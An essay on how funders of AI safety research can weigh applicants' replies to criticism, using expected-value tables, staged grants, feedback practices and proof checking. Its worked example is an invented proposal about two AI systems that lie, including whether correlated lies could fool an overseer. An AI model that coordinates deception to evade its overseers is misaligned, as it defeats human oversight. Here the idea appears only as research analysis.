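Nobody has measured how much more often applicants with sound proposals update in response to criticism than applicants with unsound ones, so funders have to guess this likelihood ratio. Its exact value matters only when a proposal is close to the line between funding and refusal.

Suppose a grant costs $40,000, a sound theory would be worth $800,000 to the funder, and an unsound one would be worth nothing. The grant breaks even when the theory has a 5% chance of being sound. The table applies the invented ratios used earlier, 2 for updating and 0.27 for escalating, to proposals with different starting chances of being sound.

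| Chance before the reply | After updating | After escalating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | Refuse either way |
| 4% | 7.7% | 1.1% | Depends on the reply |
| 30% | 46% | 10% | Fund either way |

With these ratios, a reply can change the decision only if the reviewer's earlier estimate was between about 2.6% and 16%. Below that range, even a graceful concession leaves the chance too small to justify the grant. Above it, the grant is worth making even after an angry reply, unless the applicant would take up a lot of staff time.

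Funders face close cases of this kind. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a fictionalised list of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or refused, includes a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research.

### What moves the threshold

If the same theory needed a $400,000 grant, it would need a 50% chance of being sound to justify the funding. No single reply could raise a 4% chance that far. For a $5,000 grant, the threshold would be about 0.6%, and even the escalating applicant in the middle row would clear it. The threshold also rises if the funder has better uses for its money. If its other grants return $3 of value per dollar, a $40,000 grant needs a 15% chance.

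Rare large successes make replies harder to use. EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to yield little or nothing, and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. Suppose one sound theory in ten is worth $8 million and the other nine are worth nothing. The average is still $800,000, so the threshold is still 5%. But the funder now needs to know how applicants with $8 million theories respond to objections, and they may not respond like other applicants with sound theories. Nobody knows what share of them update, but if it is only 20%, the same as among applicants with unsound theories, an update is almost no evidence of a great success.

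Getting and reading a reply might take a reviewer two hours, or $200 at $100 an hour. If 1,000 proposals each had a 4% chance of being sound and the funder ignored replies, it would refuse them all. If it funded everyone who updated or defended, it would make 512 grants, 32 of them for sound theories. The grants would cost $20.5 million and the theories would be worth $25.6 million, a gain of about $5,100 per proposal considered, far more than the $200 spent on each reply. For the other two rows of the table, the funder would make the same decision whatever the applicant wrote.

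A funder should sort its applications first and raise objections only with the borderline applicants. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020. Spending two hours on each would have taken about 1,750 hours, or about a year's work for one person. If a fifth were borderline, spending two hours on each of those would have taken about 350 hours.

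### Three views on how much replies should count

A reply isn't stronger evidence because funders have little else to go on, and a reviewer who has only a reply with a ratio of 2 should remain very unsure. Some people would still weigh replies heavily because other evidence is scarce. The organisers of Lightcone Commons write that there are very few reliable proxies for telling good grants from bad ones, and even fewer that are difficult to game. A reply is at least about the proposal, unlike the reputation of the applicant's university. Supporters can also argue that the funder has to decide anyway, which is a good answer for the 4% proposal if nobody better informed is available, but often somebody is. If a logician charges $800 for a day's reading, a funder considering a $40,000 grant can usually afford to hire one.

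A more cautious funder would use replies only to turn away applicants whom nobody could work with. Escalation remains a bad sign even after applicants learn that funders are watching. The main objection is that this rule wastes information, since an applicant who shows exactly why a criticism fails has given the reviewer a reason to think better of the theory. Supporters of the rule can answer that the explanation is part of the argument for the theory, so the reviewer can count it when assessing that argument. A reviewer could also abuse the rule by calling anyone irritating "impossible to work with". A funder can limit this by deciding the grounds for rejection in advance, such as a threat, or personal attacks that continue after a warning.

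Others would ignore conduct and judge only the argument. They reason that the argument screens off conduct: once reviewers have assessed the argument, the applicant's conduct adds no evidence about whether it is correct. Their rule would have kept Semmelweis's open letters from counting against him. But reviewers can't tell from the draft how the applicant would handle mistakes in later work. The best answer is that a reply to a new objection is a small sample of that work. An expert can grade a repair on whether it is correct and how far it extends, regardless of how graciously the applicant made it.

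This last answer seems right, and it limits the role of conduct. Reviewers should assess the content of a reply as part of the argument, and treat bad conduct as a sign that the grant will probably take up extra staff time. They should refuse a grant for conduct alone only on grounds they set beforehand. If nobody can assess the content, how the applicant generally responds should decide only close cases.

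### A procedure, applied to an invented proposal

An engineer who has published nothing on alignment asks for $40,000 to spend six months on a theorem about AI systems that lie. Suppose each of two systems would lie about a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If they lie independently, both will lie about the same plan only 1% of the time, so an overseer who questions both is much harder to fool. The engineer wants to prove under what conditions this reasoning holds for systems more capable than their overseers. A reviewer gives the proposal a 4% chance of being sound.

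1. Pick the strongest objection and have a second expert confirm it. The reviewer thinks the systems might secretly exchange messages, or might lie on the same occasions because they learned from the same data. A statistician points out that page 6 already rules out messages, but confirms the other objection. If the systems always lie together, both lie 10% of the time and the second gives no protection.

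2. Put the objection in writing and allow a week for the reply. The reviewer quotes the assumption of independence and asks what happens to the theorem without it. She also notes privately what an adequate answer would have to cover.

3. Ask the applicant to restate the objection, name the premise he disputes and describe a result that would refute him. The engineer agrees that the lies may coincide but denies that he needs full independence. Let r be the correlation between the lies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Both systems then lie with probability 0.01 + 0.09r, which stays below 2% as long as r is below about 0.11. He restricts the theorem to that range and says it would be useless if shared training data always pushed r higher.

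4. Question him live about something in his own reply. The reviewer asks how anyone could measure r, since the lies that matter most are the ones overseers miss. After a pause, he suggests training systems to lie in known cases, then admits that those lies might not behave like real ones. Someone who had pasted in a language model's answer would probably struggle here. Afterwards he has a day to correct in writing anything he expressed badly.

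5. Have someone who doesn't know who the applicant is score the content. A colleague removes his name and any remarks about the reviewer, then gives the objection and his answers to a scorer who hasn't heard the reviewer's opinion. The scorer gives full marks for the restatement and the disputed premise, but half marks for the refuting result because nobody can yet measure r. If the theory is already on a public forum, the scorer may recognise it and should say so.

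6. Record conduct separately, as a list of what the applicant did. The engineer called the question about r "a trick" and apologised the next morning. The reviewer writes that down but doesn't add that he is defensive. The person making the decision sees this record only after seeing the content score.

7. If doubt remains, offer a small first grant tied to a result that someone can check. The funder offers the engineer $8,000 for six weeks, in which he must find a way to estimate r that the statistician accepts. He gets the other $32,000 if he succeeds.

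If the funder guesses a ratio of 2 for the engineer's answers, the engineer's theory has a 7.7% chance of being sound, and a full grant would gain about $21,500 on average. If 80% of applicants with sound theories and 20% of those with unsound ones would pass the first stage, the staged offer would gain about $33,400 on average, because the funder would usually lose $8,000 on an unsound theory instead of $40,000. The staged offer would have been worth making even at 4%, when the full grant wasn't.

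Staging has drawbacks. In this example it loses one in five sound theories, and the engineer may not be able to leave his job for six weeks' pay. EA Funds says founders similarly have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. But it also says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all.

Funders already award much larger grants in stages. In its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, Open Philanthropy said it typically preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider renewal once it had more evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes the same funder's Project Tailwind, which offers new AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build at scale.

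The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to prepare for a competitive $10 million second round, with a "Demo Day" during that time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, compares this to a startup accelerator. A team competing against seven others has a reason to hide the weakest step in its argument, whereas the engineer gets the rest of his money only by working on the weakest step in his own.

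A first stage can also help applicants who don't have an answer yet. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. Nobody has collected a dataset or agreed on a measure of success, so a panel may prefer a project on English, and the lack of past research keeps the smaller language poorly studied. An outsider with a good question may likewise need a few weeks' paid work before they can answer an objection.

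The procedure might take eight hours of other people's time, or $800. Finding the people may be harder than paying them. ERR's *Euroopa tippgrantide sõel tiheneb, Eesti kaalub teadlastele lisatuge* reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications in its latest starting-grant round, up 60% in a year, partly because more researchers were eligible. Estonia's research agency uses three reviewers per project, and funders are discussing whether to ask for fewer. Alignment funders may find mathematicians more easily. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027.

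### What funders owe applicants

A funder can't fairly judge how applicants handle criticism without giving them specific criticism and time to answer it. An applicant can respond to "your theorem assumes that the lies are independent", but "we had concerns about rigour" is too vague to answer. Rejected applicants also deserve a reason, though how detailed it should be depends on how much work the funder asked them to do.

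Under published practice, most applicants get less than this. Open Philanthropy told applicants to its governance call that it didn't plan to give feedback on most expressions of interest, because it expected a high volume and had limited staff, though it planned to answer everyone, usually within a week. Applicants could discuss objections with a grant investigator only after the funder had accepted a full proposal for investigation. This limit seems reasonable for the expression of interest, which the funder said should take no more than an hour, but less so for the full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours.

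Lightcone Commons leaves more to individual evaluators. Its *Apply for funding* says that evaluators may publish the order in which they would fund projects, so an applicant could find out where an evaluator ranked her without learning why.

*Some feedback please, esp. if it's about the content, ToC, methods, etc*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that funders should give at least some feedback, encourage applicants to respond briefly, and ideally make the exchange public. The argument is that the field is very uncertain about which approaches work, so an objection that only the funder sees is wasted. This applies well to conceptual proposals, where a good objection may be useful to everyone working on the problem. But funders should publish the exchange only with the applicant's consent, because a public rejection can harm a newcomer's reputation for years.

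The usual reply is that feedback takes too much time. A short reason needn't take long, however. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* complains that many organisations send everyone the same letter, whether the person narrowly missed a place, needs more training or applied to the wrong programme. A funder could similarly choose from a few standard reasons:

- the money ran out;
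- the argument fails at a particular step;
- the result would be worth too little;
- another funder would suit the project better;
- nobody here could judge the theory.

Outsiders especially need to hear the last reason when it is true, because they may otherwise think they were refused because of their ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund didn't fund roughly 615 applications in the year to March 2023, and spending five minutes on reasons for each would have taken about 51 hours.

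An applicant who has answered a written objection and sat through a call should get more than a standard reason for the rejection. The funder should say which objection decided the matter and whether the applicant's conduct counted. If it did, the funder should name the incident, in case the reviewer has the facts wrong. The applicant can then correct factual errors once, but the funder doesn't owe them another round of argument.

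A funder can be specific without identifying its reviewers. When Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI in 2016, it published the outside reviews of MIRI's finished papers without the reviewers' names. Few funders will pay an applicant for time spent on a review, as Open Philanthropy partly did with MIRI, but they should remember that even an hour-long call takes time from the applicant's other work. In Bak-Coleman's example, 300 applicants for a one-year fellowship each spend a day applying, which adds up to more working days than the fellowship funds.

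### What machines can check

A computer can already check some of the engineer's proposal. Lean, the proof-checking language used in the dispute over the abc conjecture, could confirm that his formula for two lying systems follows from the definition of correlation. Longer proofs are also becoming easier to check, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. If an outsider claims a finished proof, a funder can reasonably ask for it in Lean, or pay for the translation as a first stage.

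Lean may accept a proof that is useless to the funder. Suppose the corrigibility applicant has made her definition so strict that no possible system meets it. Her theorem that no system meeting the definition resists shutdown is then true because no such systems exist, and Lean will accept it. The reviewer can catch this by also asking for a proof that some particular system meets the definition. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, but the list won't include an assumption written into the theorem's statement, so someone still has to read that statement.

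Language models can search for counterexamples and suggest objections, but there is less evidence on whether they can judge a whole proposal. UKRI plans a trial that will compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. The trial will show how often they agree, but not which was right when they disagree. UKRI could follow up the projects it funded, but many of those it refused will never have produced results. UKRI says it will keep human judgement central. It is also introducing interviews for higher-risk awards, which suggests it doesn't want to rely on written applications alone.

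Using a model as the second expert has a further problem if the applicant used the same model to write the proposal, because it may miss the same flaw both times. A different model would help, but models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

Proof also cannot settle some of the disputed premises. Whether r stays below 0.11 depends on how future systems behave, and the engineer has no data on systems more capable than their overseers. Whether the corrigibility applicant's definition is good enough depends partly on what people want from a system that accepts correction. A model may produce a useful argument on either question, but the funder still has to decide whether it is convincing enough to justify spending $40,000.
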